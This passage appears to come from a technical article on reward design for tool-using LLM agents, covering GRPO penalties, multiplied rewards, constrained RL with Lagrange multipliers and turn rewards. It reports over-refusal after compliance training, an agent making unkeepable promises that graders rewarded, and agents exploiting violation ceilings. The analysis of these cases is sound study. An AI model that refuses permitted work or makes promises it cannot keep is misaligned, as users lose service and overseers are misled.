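Adding the three correctness scores instead of multiplying them raised tool errors from 15% to 22%. Liu attributes this to the sum letting the model make up for the wrong tool with good parameters. This is plausible, because accurate parameters are worthless in a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The gap is probably too large to be due to the choice of the 500 test queries. However, Liu reports no repeated training runs and doesn't give the weights used in the sum, which also affect how much correctness counts relative to format and efficiency.

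The pass-or-fail reward did about as well as the added scores. Splitting correctness into parts therefore brought no visible benefit until Liu multiplied them.

The product also gives partial credit, unlike a pass-or-fail test. An attempt that calls one of two required tools, with perfect parameters, scores 0.5 for correctness. The score falls to 0 only if the attempt invents a tool name, calls none of the required tools or gets the parameters entirely wrong.

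Multiplying scores makes the reward depend on every grader working. When a backend team renamed a data field, the accuracy score was zero for two days. In a product, one broken grader like this makes the correctness reward zero for every rollout, whereas a sum would still have counted the other scores.

### A penalty of ten under GRPO

The other parts of Liu's reward add up to between 0 and 3, so any penalty above 3 scores every attempt with a detected violation below every clean attempt. Yet Liu reports that a penalty of 5 was insufficient and that 20 was no better than 10, without giving violation rates for 5 or 20.

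GRPO's normalisation makes this result hard to explain. Take a group in which seven compliant rollouts score 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.0, and one violator would have scored 3 without the penalty. Dividing by eight in the standard deviation, as Liu does, gives:

| Penalty | Violator's reward | Violator's advantage | Worst compliant rollout | Best compliant rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
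| 4 | −1 | −2.54 | −0.10 | +0.71 |
| 5 | −2 | −2.58 | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| 10 | −7 | −2.63 | +0.20 | +0.51 |
| 20 | −17 | −2.64 | +0.29 | +0.44 |
| No violator in the group | – | – | −1.58 | +1.19 |

Doubling the penalty from 5 to 10 strengthens the push against the violator by only 2%, but halves the difference between the best and worst compliant rollouts, from 0.65 to 0.31. Without a violator, training would clearly discourage the rollout that scored 2.0. With a violator and a penalty of 10, it reinforces all seven compliant rollouts, including that one, almost equally. If a penalty of 5 really was too small, the cause must be something other than the ranking of the rollouts, possibly just variation between training runs.

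*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that as one reward in a group of G becomes extreme, its advantage approaches √(G − 1) in size. The other advantages all approach 1/√(G − 1) with the opposite sign, so the differences among them vanish. For a group of eight, the limits are 2.65 and 0.38. The paper is about faulty rewards, but the same arithmetic applies to a deliberate penalty.

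Part of their remedy is to compress extreme scores before normalising. They replace each score's distance u from a robust centre with u ÷ √(1 + (u/κ)²), which stays close to u when u is small and never exceeds κ in size. In the example with a penalty of 10, the violator gets an advantage of −2.11 if the centre is the group's median of 2.5 and κ is 1. The compliant rollouts then range from −0.95 to +0.95, which again separates good answers from mediocre ones. A simpler remedy is to set the penalty just above the total of the other rewards.

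Earlier work on safe reinforcement learning, outside language models, also looked for the smallest penalty that is large enough. *ROSARL* (2023) notes that small penalties leave unsafe behaviour in place and that large ones can slow learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a sufficient size for agents that earn rewards at every step. Suppose each step earns between r_min and r_max, later steps count less by a factor γ each, and an unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps, after which the agent pays C at every step. Every unsafe action then ranks below every safe one if

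C > (r_max − r_min) ÷ γ^H − r_max.

Discounting shrinks the penalty more the later a violation occurs, so the penalty has to grow with that delay. Because Liu scores whole attempts without discounting, a penalty above 3 is enough to rank them.

GRPO can reinforce violations even when the reward ranks rollouts correctly. If all eight rollouts in a group break the rule, the penalty cancels in the normalisation, and the most successful rollout gets a positive advantage. Setting the whole reward to 0 after a violation avoids this, because the group then contributes nothing to the update.

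Liu's figures also suggest that the size of the penalty mattered little. Liu describes a pass-or-fail reward that gives a violating attempt a 0, like any other failure. The violation rate was 6.5% after training with this reward and 6.2% with the version that used added scores and a penalty of 10, a difference of one or two queries in 500.

### The violations that the checker missed

Late in GRPO training, Liu's compliance checker was flagging fewer than 3% of rollouts, but some violations remained that it could not detect. In one example, an adviser asked whether a client had made any large recent redemptions. After GRPO, the agent reported a redemption of $500,000, then suggested that the client might be losing confidence in the market and recommended monitoring her emotional state. The answer passed the checker because it guaranteed no return and named no stock, but it made an unsupported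 claim about the client and encouraged the adviser to act on it. After the DPO stage, the agent gave only the amount and the period.

A penalty can outrank every other reward only when the grader detects the violation. To cover ambiguous cases, Liu sampled four to six replies to each of 2,500 sensitive queries, and two compliance officers compared them. The officers agreed 84% of the time, and a third officer decided the rest. This produced 2,038 pairs in about three weeks of part-time work.

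The first model trained on these pairs refused 8% of the time when it should have helped. Liu added about 300 pairs in which a helpful reply beat an overcautious one, and raised β, the DPO setting that keeps the model close to its reference, from 0.1 to 0.2. Over-refusal fell to 1.5%. Liu made both changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Pairs chosen only for compliance can teach a model that refusing is the safest answer, so it makes sense to include pairs that favor helpful replies over overcautious ones from the start.

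Liu credits the DPO stage with the improvement in compliance. The violation rate fell from 12% to 0.8%, but 5.8 percentage points of that drop came before DPO, in the version that adds the scores. The other 5.4 points reflect both DPO and the switch from adding scores to multiplying them, because Liu gives no violation rate for the multiplied version before DPO. DPO probably removed most of the remaining violations, but the table doesn't include the figure needed to confirm this.

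The source of the headline figures is also unclear. Liu presents the fall to 0.8% as a result of three months in production, but the same numbers appear as scores on the 500-query test, where 0.8% is four queries. The list of live measurements does not include violations. Liu attributes the rise in completed tasks, from 88% to 91%, to the DPO stage in one place and to three months of retraining on failed queries in another.

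The live measurements are encouraging. More than 80 advisers used the agent for over 1,200 queries a day. Compared with the previous system, the share of queries they had to retry by hand fell from 28% to 9%, the share they abandoned fell from 35% to 14%, and the average consultation took 7 minutes instead of 12. But this was a before-and-after comparison of two very different systems, so it is weak evidence about the reward's effect. Liu is the paper's only author and lists no affiliation, and nobody else can rerun the main test because its queries are private. The agent also beat published results for older systems on two public tests of tool use, but those tests don't cover compliance.

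### How often a product gives no signal

Multiplying yes-or-no scores rewards only the attempts that meet every condition. If an agent meets each of four independent conditions 60% of the time, it meets all four in 0.6⁴, or 13%, of its attempts. In a group of eight attempts, all eight then score 0 33% of the time. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls the prompts that produce such groups zero-variance prompts.

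| Chance of meeting each condition | Chance of meeting all four | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% | 94% |
| 60% | 13% | 33% |
| 80% | 41% | 1.5% |

The problem is less severe when the same attempts tend to meet all the conditions. Doubling the group size to 16 cuts the share of silent groups in the middle row to 11%, but it also doubles the number of conversations. Even in groups that aren't silent, an attempt that meets three conditions gets no more credit than one that meets none.

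In tests on mathematics and brevity, Li and colleagues used one reward that counted an answer only if it was both correct and under 200 tokens. Before training, just 0.3% of Qwen3-4B's answers on held-out problems met both conditions, and at that rate about 98% of groups of eight would contain no success. A long, correct solution earned the same 0 as a wrong one, while a short guess occasionally earned a point by luck. The trained model answered in nine tokens and solved 21.9% of the problems within four tries, compared with 58.1% under their conditional reward.

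Liu's agent started from a much better position, with 45% of its rollouts already scoring above 0 for correctness after supervised fine-tuning, rising to 78% during training. If rollouts succeeded independently at the starting rate, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would have no positive correctness score. Real queries differ in difficulty, so the true share was probably higher, but the format and efficiency scores could still separate the rollouts in those groups. Liu's three factors are also prerequisites for one another, whereas a correct answer is useful even when it is long.

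A product should therefore work well when the model can already satisfy all its conditions fairly often and success on one is worthless without the others. An agent that hasn't yet learned a long procedure first needs partial credit or more demonstrations. The practitioners' log *What Broke & Why* also warns that, on very hard tasks, a strict gate leaves the model with nothing to learn from. It recommends multiplying rewards for good behaviour by f × σ(f), where f is the correctness score and σ the logistic function. This factor is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-correct one and 0.73 for a correct one. The log's argument against a hard cut-off is partly mistaken, because GRPO doesn't need a differentiable reward, but partial credit does give the model something to improve on.

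Scores that merely refine the result should reduce the reward without cancelling it. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiplied the task reward by

1 ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ average length in the group),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The factor is always above 0, so a correct answer keeps some reward however long it is, and a wrong answer earns nothing for being short. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, their model scored 44.0 with an average of 8,760 tokens, compared with 41.0 and 12,885 tokens for ordinary GRPO. When they added a length penalty instead, performance on the task got worse at every weight they tried.

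A difference in length changes a summed reward by the same amount whether the answer is good or bad, whereas in a product the task reward R multiplies that difference, so the effect disappears when R is 0. If R can only be 0 or 1, the product is the same as a conditional reward. Negative scores would need a change of sign, as in the hotel negotiator's formula.

For the returns desk, a reward built on these results might be

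reward = rule kept × return filed × (1 + courtesy) ÷ 2,

with each score between 0 and 1. A forbidden refund or a refusal earns 0, a curt but correct return earns 0.5, and a courteous one earns 1. Requests that the shop has to turn down need a different second factor, such as whether the agent explained the rule and offered what it could.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a product reward that deals with this last problem. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as helpfulness times safety, each graded from 0 to 1. A reply with a severe violation scores 0 for safety, so it earns no reward. A reply that declines the request can still score well on helpfulness if it explains why and offers safe alternatives, so a bare refusal is no longer the obvious way to stay safe.

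The researchers compared this method with refusal training on two otherwise matched models. Human reviewers judged replies to about 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of replies from the model trained with this method safe, compared with 87% for the other, and found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The two models differed in their fine-tuning examples as well as their rewards, and neither used a sum of the same scores, so the experiment supports the method as a whole but does not isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

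With a graded product, helpfulness can also make up for some loss of safety. A fully helpful reply with a safety score of 0.7 earns 0.7, more than a perfectly safe reply with a helpfulness score of 0.6. If the shop considers even a hint of a forbidden refund unacceptable, its grader has to give any reply containing one a safety score of 0.

### Strict orders of priority

Even if a penalty is large enough that every conversation with a violation scores below every clean one, an agent that breaks the rule more often can still earn a higher average reward. Suppose one agent files 95% of returns and breaks the refund rule in 1% of conversations, while another files 60% and breaks it in 0.9%. With one point for filing and a penalty of 10, their average rewards are 0.85 and 0.51, so training favours the first agent. A strict order would rank the second agent higher because it has fewer violations.

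*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines the best policy as one that maximises the first reward signal and, among all policies that do so, maximises the second, and so on down the list. This order is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that, in general, no single number can reproduce such an order, because even the smallest gain on the first signal must outweigh any gain on the second.

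Few shops would give up a third of their filed returns to prevent one violation in a thousand conversations. Graders are also too noisy to measure such a difference reliably. The algorithms of Skalse and colleagues include a small tolerance for technical reasons, and a shop could set a larger one. If it treated violation rates within 0.2 percentage points as equal, it would prefer the agent that files more returns.

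One of their algorithms improves the first signal, records the level it reaches, and then improves the second while keeping the first within the tolerance of that level. In practice it runs both steps together at different speeds. The designer doesn't have to know in advance how low a violation rate is achievable, as a fixed limit would require. But the algorithm keeps pushing violations down even when doing so makes service much worse. Its guarantees cover only the policy that training eventually reaches, not behaviour during training.

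*SPA* (2025) puts harmlessness before helpfulness in language models. It trains on pairs in which one answer is better by both measures, and rejects fully optimising one goal before starting on the other as infeasible. Yuan and colleagues, who designed PAPO, also tried safety as the main signal and helpfulness as the secondary one in models that handle images and text. Safety improved and the models stayed helpful, though PAPO only softens conflicts between the two and does not enforce a strict order.

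Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, apply an order of priority to each attempt separately. They first train a specialist model for each aim or group of related aims. The model in training, called the student, then answers a question, and graders check the answer against the aims in order of priority. The specialist for the first aim that the answer fails becomes the teacher, and the student learns to imitate that specialist's probabilities for each token of the student's own answer. If a lower-priority teacher's correction would conflict with a higher-priority specialist, a further step removes the conflicting part.

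In the returns desk example, a teacher specialized in compliance would correct a rollout that promised a forbidden refund, and a teacher specialized in completing tasks would correct one that followed the rule but filed nothing. Unlike a product of rewards under GRPO, this lets the student learn even when every rollout in the group fails, because the teacher's correction doesn't depend on comparing rollouts.

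In mathematics, with a model of about 30 billion parameters and four specialists, the student kept about 90% of the specialists' gains in both accuracy and correct reasoning, compared with about 57% for the next best method. With two specialists, the student kept the full gains in accuracy and reasoning quality but only 46.9% of the gain in conciseness, the lowest priority. Jang and colleagues first had to train every specialist with reinforcement learning, so a shop would still need a reward that produces a good compliance teacher. If that teacher had learned to follow the rule by refusing, the student would copy the refusals.

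## Setting a maximum rate of violations

A shop that chooses a weight or a penalty can't tell in advance how often the trained agent will break the rule, but it can usually say how many violations it would tolerate. In constrained reinforcement learning, the shop sets that limit directly, at, say, 1% of conversations for the refund rule. Training then adjusts the penalty to find the agent that files the most returns within the limit. Both of the agents compared under a strict order of priority stay within this limit, so the shop would choose the one that files 95% of returns over the one that files 60%.

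### A penalty that changes during training

Let R be the average reward, C the violation rate and d the ceiling. The problem is to

maximise R, subject to C ≤ d.

The standard method puts the reward and the condition into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = R − λ × (C − d).

The multiplier, λ, is never negative. Training changes the model to make L larger and changes λ to make L smaller. While λ stays fixed, d has no effect on the model's update, so each violation simply costs λ points. After each batch of rollouts, training updates the multiplier:

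new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (observed violation rate − ceiling)).

Suppose the ceiling is 1%, the multiplier is 1 and the step size is 10, and the model broke the rule in 4% of the latest batch. The new multiplier is 1 + 10 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 1.3. If filing a return earns one point, the penalty for a violation is now larger than the reward for filing. If the rate then fell to 0.5%, the multiplier would drop to 1.25.

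When the rule conflicts with the task, the multiplier should settle at a value that holds the violation rate at the ceiling. If the rule is easy to keep, the multiplier falls to zero, which removes the penalty until the violation rate exceeds the ceiling again.

A low ceiling lets the multiplier rise much faster than it can fall. If the ceiling is 1%, the observed rate can be far above it but at most one percentage point below it. With a step size of 10, a batch with a violation rate of 20% adds 1.9 to the multiplier, while a batch with no violations subtracts only 0.1. A model that breaks the rule often early in training can therefore build up a penalty that makes it overcautious long after it has improved. Teams can limit this by capping the multiplier, but the cap may be too low to enforce the ceiling.

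### Counting rare violations

The multiplier depends on an estimated rate, and rare events are hard to estimate. If an agent's true violation rate is 1%, a batch of 256 conversations contains 2.6 violations on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. About 8% of such batches contain none, and about 12% contain five or more, which gives an estimated rate of about 2% or higher. The multiplier then changes even though the agent's behaviour hasn't. If the batch consists of 32 prompts with eight rollouts each, the count varies even more, because rollouts from the same prompt tend to fail together.

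Averaging over ten batches reduces the typical error in the rate from 0.6 to 0.2 percentage points. However, the multiplier then responds more slowly, and the older batches come from earlier versions of the model. A smaller step size also makes the multiplier more stable but slower to respond.

Neither remedy corrects a biased grader. The grader in the earlier example had a false-alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10%. It would flag 2% of conversations even if the agent never broke the rule, so an agent could meet a 1% ceiling on flagged conversations only by also learning to avoid false alarms. The multiplier would keep rising, and the agent might stop mentioning the Mastercard altogether. To hold the true rate at 1%, the team would have to set the ceiling on flags at about 2.9% (0.9% from violations the grader catches and 1.98% from false alarms) and update it whenever the grader's error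 rates changed.

### From chat safety to agents

Two methods from 2023 applied multipliers to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's preferences. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then used PPO to maximise the first score minus λ times the second. Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained RLHF set thresholds on the individual parts of a combined reward, so that training would not over-optimise any of them. Several later methods pursue the goal of Safe RLHF with variants of DPO, and Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) review them in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. Other researchers have used constrained training to reduce agents' running costs. In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, Si, Jang and colleagues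 (2025) trained a small controller to choose between a cheap model's answer, an expensive model's answer and another round of work. The controller was trained to minimise cost while meeting a required level of reliability, and it cut costs by up to 30% compared with other cost-aware methods.

### Multipliers under GRPO

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues adapted the method to GRPO in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). For each constraint, they record a 1 when a rollout breaks it and a 0 otherwise, so the average is a violation rate. They also rescale the multipliers so that the multipliers and the weight on the main reward add up to 1. A constraint that the model keeps breaking can then dominate the update without increasing the total weight.

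The obvious approach is to subtract the weighted costs from the reward and normalise the total within each group, but this distorts multipliers just as it distorts fixed weights. Girgis and colleagues show that, in terms of separately normalised signals, each one really counts for

effective weight = chosen weight × standard deviation of the signal ÷ standard deviation of the total.

The table applies this formula to three kinds of group.

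| What differs between rollouts | Chosen weights (reward, rule) | Summing before normalising | Normalising before summing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether they keep the rule | 0.90, 0.10 | Rule counts 1.00 | Rule counts 0.10 |
| Both, with equal spread and no correlation | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.99, 0.11 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| Only the reward | 0.05, 0.95 | Reward counts 1.00 | Reward counts 0.05 |

Multipliers add a further problem because they change during training. Each change alters the standard deviation of the total, and therefore the effective weight of every other signal. Raising a multiplier in response to violations might have little effect, and lowering it might still leave the rule over-enforced.

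The remedy is to normalise each signal separately before applying the multipliers, as in the first step of GDPO. Each multiplier then affects the update in proportion to its size. This doesn't exactly reproduce the original Lagrangian, because how strongly the update discourages a violation still depends on how common violations are in the group.

A multiplier, like a fixed weight, has no effect in groups where every rollout follows the rule. If 1% of rollouts violate the rule, about 92% of groups of eight contain no violations, and those groups train the agent only on its other objectives.

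### The gridworld agent and its allowance

The first test used a 10-by-10 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal, avoid the lava that covered a fifth of the squares and keep its battery above 10%. Girgis and colleagues set a maximum rate of 1% for each kind of violation and trained each version five times. When they summed the signals before normalising them, both violation rates quickly fell almost to zero and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. When they normalised first, training was more stable, and the multipliers let the violation rates rise towards 1%.

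The agent had learned to commit as many violations as the ceiling allowed, which is the correct solution to the problem as stated. If crossing lava occasionally helps the agent reach the goal, the best policy under a 1% ceiling crosses it 1% of the time. Under that ceiling, a shop with 100,000 conversations a month would be accepting up to 1,000 forbidden refunds or promises. The shop should set the ceiling at a rate it would accept and not expect the agent to stay well below it. If it wants as few violations as possible and can accept fewer completed tasks, the version with almost no violations might suit it better, even though that version's low rate was a side effect of distorted weights.

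### Driving

The second test used NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark in which a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters planned the next four seconds of driving. The overall score multiplies pass-or-fail safety checks by a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar qualities. Girgis and colleagues maximised the weighted average and required the model to pass each of three checks 99% of the time: causing no collision, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. They also trained a model directly on the benchmark's overall score.

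| Training | Overall score, real scenes | On drivable area, real scenes | Progress, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.651 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, multiplicative score | 0.612 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, best fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.385 |
| Constraints, summing first | 0.743 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.436 |
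| Constraints, normalising first | 0.774 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.516 |
| PPO with the same constraints | 0.737 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.536 |

Training on the multiplicative score made the model worse at what that score measures. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to a sparse signal, since any failed check reduces the reward to zero. That may not be the full explanation, because the starting model already passed each check in at least 79% of the real scenes. When every rollout in a group passes all the checks, their rewards differ only in progress and comfort, and GRPO scales small differences up to the same size as large ones. This would fit the results, in which progress rose from 0.836 to 0.944 while the share of scenes without an at-fault collision fell from 0.953 to 0.897.

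The multipliers' effects during training matched the analysis of effective weights. When the signals were summed before normalisation, the multiplier for the drivable area approached its maximum of 1 and the main reward's weight approached zero, but the model kept making more progress and missed the 99% target. When the signals were normalised separately, the model improved on the drivable area within about 1,000 steps and made less progress. At around 2,500 steps, collisions became more common, and training shifted weight from the drivable area to collisions.

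The difference between the two constrained GRPO versions is more convincing on the 5,462 synthetic scenes, which start the car in a bad position or heading, than on the 450 real ones. PPO did slightly better than either on the synthetic scenes, but it needs a value model. All the constrained methods missed the 99% target for the drivable area on the real test scenes, and the best result was 92.8%.

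### Correct answers under pressure to be brief

The last test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The main reward was for short answers. The constraints required 99% of answers to have the right format and 99% to be whole numbers, and set a minimum rate of correct answers that depended on the model's size. Results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with a 95% target for correctness, were:

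| Method | Correct answers | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with constraints | 89.1% | 328 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalising first | 88.7% | 257 |
| GDPO | 76.8% | 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, summing first | 73.1% | 120 |

GDPO traded accuracy for much shorter answers, while constrained GRPO nearly matched PPO's accuracy without a value model. On the 3-billion-parameter model, constrained GRPO reached 80.2%, compared with 77.0% for GDPO and 64.2% for PPO. These results show the value of stating a minimum, but they don't rule out GDPO doing as well with different weights. Girgis and colleagues don't report the untrained models' accuracy, so it is unclear whether training raised accuracy or only limited how much it fell.

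The models met every threshold on the training problems, but constrained GRPO missed the correctness target on the test problems at all three model sizes. A ceiling applies to the training conversations, so a shop has to measure the violation rate again on new ones. Si and colleagues adjust their controller's decision threshold on held-out questions after training, which can correct such a gap when the system has a threshold to adjust.

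A constraint that the model can't meet can also interfere with the other objectives. The weights add up to 1, so the weight on that constraint keeps growing while the others shrink. For this reason, Girgis and colleagues set lower correctness targets for their smaller models, and they suggest that future work tighten thresholds gradually during training.

### A limit on compensation vouchers

The test closest to a service desk comes from the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, trained agents to handle complaints about late, damaged or missing food. The agent could talk to the customer or issue a voucher, with vouchers capped at 30% of conversations. A limit on the average suits vouchers well because they are legitimate but become too expensive when issued too often.

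The reward for each turn combined the customer's final satisfaction, a judge model's score for that turn and a penalty of λ if the agent issued a voucher. To reduce swings in λ, Gao and colleagues used a PID controller, a standard engineering method for keeping a quantity near a target:

new λ = λ + a × error + b × sum of errors so far + c × change in error,

where the error is the observed voucher rate minus 30%, and the controller keeps λ between zero and a maximum. The first term is the ordinary multiplier update. The second adds pressure when the rate stays too high for a long time. The third responds to the direction of change. If the rate falls from 40% to 36%, this term is negative and slows the rise in λ before the rate reaches the ceiling.

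They tested the agents three times on each of 80 simulated customers, played by a different language model from the one used in training. Satisfaction is scored from 1 to 5. The hard setting has more uncooperative customers.

| Agent | Vouchers, hard | Satisfaction, hard | Vouchers, easy | Satisfaction, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70.0% | 1.91 | 70.4% | 2.12 |
| 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 41.7% | 2.00 | 42.9% | 2.16 |
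| 7B, trained with the ceiling | 30.8% | 2.74 | 34.6% | 2.82 |
| 14B, supervised fine-tuning | 45.0% | 2.15 | 44.6% | 2.13 |
| 14B, trained with the ceiling | 27.5% | 3.05 | 28.7% | 3.21 |

The trained agents issued fewer vouchers and left the simulated customers more satisfied. The 14B agent stayed within the ceiling in both settings, but the 7B agent exceeded it in both. Prompting is poorly suited to this kind of limit because an agent handling one complaint has no information about how many vouchers were issued in other conversations.

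The evidence for the controller itself is weaker. With the 7B model, the voucher rate was 34.5% under the ordinary update and 30.8% under the controller. Each rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so chance could explain the difference. A fixed penalty reduced the rate to 24.6% and satisfaction to 2.52, but a smaller fixed penalty might have come closer to 30%. Removing the penalty raised the rate to 38.8% but lowered satisfaction to 2.60, which is odd because the agent was free to give more vouchers. Gao and colleagues also sum the signals before normalising them, so the distortion that Girgis and colleagues describe may affect their multiplier.

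A 30% ceiling is also much easier to enforce than a 1% one. In a batch of 256 conversations, the typical error in the count of violations is about a tenth of the expected count at 30%, but more than half of it at 1%.

The sample conversations show good judgement by the agents, but also that the graders can miss promises an agent may be unable to keep. When a customer complained about a cold crepe, the 7B agent asked for a photo and checked how soon the customer had opened the meal, then offered a small voucher. Another customer, whose pudding was cold, wanted no replacement and just asked the 14B agent to tell the restaurant. The agent promised to report the problem immediately and make sure the restaurant reviewed the order. It could only chat and issue a voucher, so it couldn't keep this promise unless another system passed the complaint on. The conversation still got full marks for communication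 and logic. A limit on vouchers increases the incentive to make free promises instead, so a company would need a separate grader, and perhaps a separate ceiling, for promises.

### Constraints from preference data

All these methods need an environment in which the agent can practise. Du and colleagues offer an alternative that needs only preference data, with one set of pairs labelled for helpfulness and another for harm.

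The first step is ordinary DPO on the helpfulness pairs, which produces a helpful model. The second trains a new model on the harm pairs. With a reply's gain defined as in DPO, its drop is its gain under the helpful model minus its gain under the new one. The second step minimises

loss = −log σ((β ÷ λ) × (drop of the more harmful reply − drop of the safer reply)).

The new model therefore learns to make the harmful reply less likely, relative to the safer one, than the helpful model does, and the multiplier λ sets by how much. If people would call one reply the more harmful of the two 88% of the time, the term inside σ must equal 2 to match. With β at 0.1, the two drops must then differ by 20 if λ is 1 and by 40 if λ is 2. This method trains only the helpful model and the final one, whereas Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the final language model.

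The simplest form of the method fixes λ at a number from 1 to 4, so nothing keeps the result below a set maximum. The full method updates λ according to how harmful the current model's replies are, so it needs new replies and a person or automated scorer to rate them. In their experiments, Du and colleagues scored the replies with an existing cost model, and the extra training took less than an hour on four GPUs.

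The tests used 7-billion-parameter chat models and two sets of prompts. On questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, both versions balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than all the alternatives. On safety prompts, they did worse than Safe RLHF, which uses much more memory. The scores came from reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. The adaptive version was trained against a cost model from the same project, so part of its gain may come from learning what those particular models score highly. None of the tests involved tools or long conversations.

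Safe RLHF and the method of Du and colleagues both limit the average of a cost score that can be negative, so five replies scoring −1 can offset one harmful reply scoring +5. A shop that wants to limit the share of conversations containing a forbidden promise should instead score each such conversation as 1 and every other conversation as 0. If it can't train online, it could train several models with different fixed multipliers, count each model's violations on the same new test conversations, and keep the most helpful model whose violation rate is within the ceiling.

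### Limits that apply to each request

Even a true violation rate can hide a serious problem within one group of customers. If customers paying by gift card make up 5% of conversations, an agent could break the refund rule in 20% of those conversations and no others, and still meet an overall ceiling of 1%.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with budgets. Its agents had to complete tasks within a stated number of steps, tool calls or tokens, and saw the remaining budget after every turn. With a single limit on how often it exceeded its budget, an agent could fail on tight budgets and still meet the limit by staying within generous ones. Lamb and colleagues therefore gave each of six budget levels its own multiplier and its own ceiling, which allowed at most 5% of attempts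 to exceed the budget.

They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on simulated phone apps and a gridworld, and compared ten ways of rewarding success within budget. The table shows five. The shortfall is the average gap, in percentage points, between a method's success rate within budget and the best method's rate at the same budget.

| Treatment of an attempt that overspends | Average shortfall |
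|---|---|
| Multiplier for each budget, plus a penalty that grows with the overspend | 2.92 |
| Reward of 0 | 3.33 |
| Reward of −1 | 6.00 |
| Multiplier for each budget only | 7.46 |
| Training stops the attempt at the budget | 7.56 |

Multipliers alone did poorly. They apply a fixed penalty to every rollout that overspends, so the penalty cancels out when all the rollouts in a group overspend. Adding a penalty that grows with the size of the overspend makes large overruns score worse than small ones, even in such a group. A similar measure of severity for a refund rule might distinguish a vague hint of a refund, a clear promise and an actual transfer.

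Withholding the reward did almost as well as the best method, and the difference is too small to be meaningful. Most comparisons used a single training run, and when Lamb and colleagues repeated one of the weaker methods, its success rates differed by around ten percentage points between runs at some budgets. A reward of −1 generally made agents stay within budget most often, but they succeeded somewhat less often.

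The agents learned to adapt to each request. With a budget of ten steps, the 9B agents trained with three of the better methods made about 1.9 tool calls per step, compared with about one for an agent trained only on success. They also adjusted to budgets they hadn't seen in training and to a different set of tasks.

A separate ceiling for each budget only partly solves the problem with averages. It stops an agent from offsetting violations of one budget by staying within another, but the agent can still offset violations between tasks with the same budget. Lamb and colleagues also cap the multipliers so that a successful attempt over budget never scores below a failed attempt within it. That order makes sense for a few extra tool calls, but a shop would want a forbidden refund to score below a refusal. The cap can also leave the rate of budget violations above 5%, and Lamb and colleagues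 say that a strict budget still needs a cutoff outside the model. A shop that can't accept a single forbidden refund likewise needs software to block it.

A shop could still set separate ceilings for gift-card refunds, expensive orders and other sensitive cases, but it would need enough conversations of each kind to measure each violation rate. If a batch of 256 conversations is split evenly among five kinds of request, each kind has about 51 conversations and, at a violation rate of 1%, about half a violation on average. The shop would have to sample the sensitive requests more often or combine counts from many batches before updating each multiplier.

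## Crediting the right turn in a long conversation

Weights, gates and ceilings determine how much each score counts, but not which turns get the credit. Basic GRPO gives every turn the same credit, so a good result can reinforce a bad promise the agent made during the conversation.

### One reward at the end or one at each turn

An *outcome reward* scores the finished conversation, for example by comparing the final database with the correct one. A *turn reward* scores a single reply or tool call. Outcome rewards give credit for any route to the right result, which makes them easier to design, but they don't distinguish good turns from bad ones. A failed attempt may contain many useful actions, and *TRACE* (2026) points out that outcome-only training gives them the same negative advantage as the eventual mistake.

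Turn rewards suit operating procedures because procedures already divide the job into steps, many of which leave a record that a grader can check. A judge model can score the other steps. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) lists one method of this kind that beat strong reinforcement-learning baselines on τ-bench, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*.

An experiment on the food-delivery agent with a voucher limit suggests that scoring each turn teaches the agent different things from the rest of the reward. Gao and colleagues had a judge score each turn against a list of principles, with 0 for a violation, 0.5 for partial compliance and 1 for full compliance. The rest of the reward consisted of the customer's final satisfaction and the voucher penalty. When they removed those two parts, the 7B agent's conversations were about as logical as with the full reward (10.21 out of 12, compared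 with 10.07), but satisfaction fell from 2.74 to 2.42 out of 5. When they removed the turn scores instead, the logic score fell to 9.56.

### Turn rewards for an airline agent

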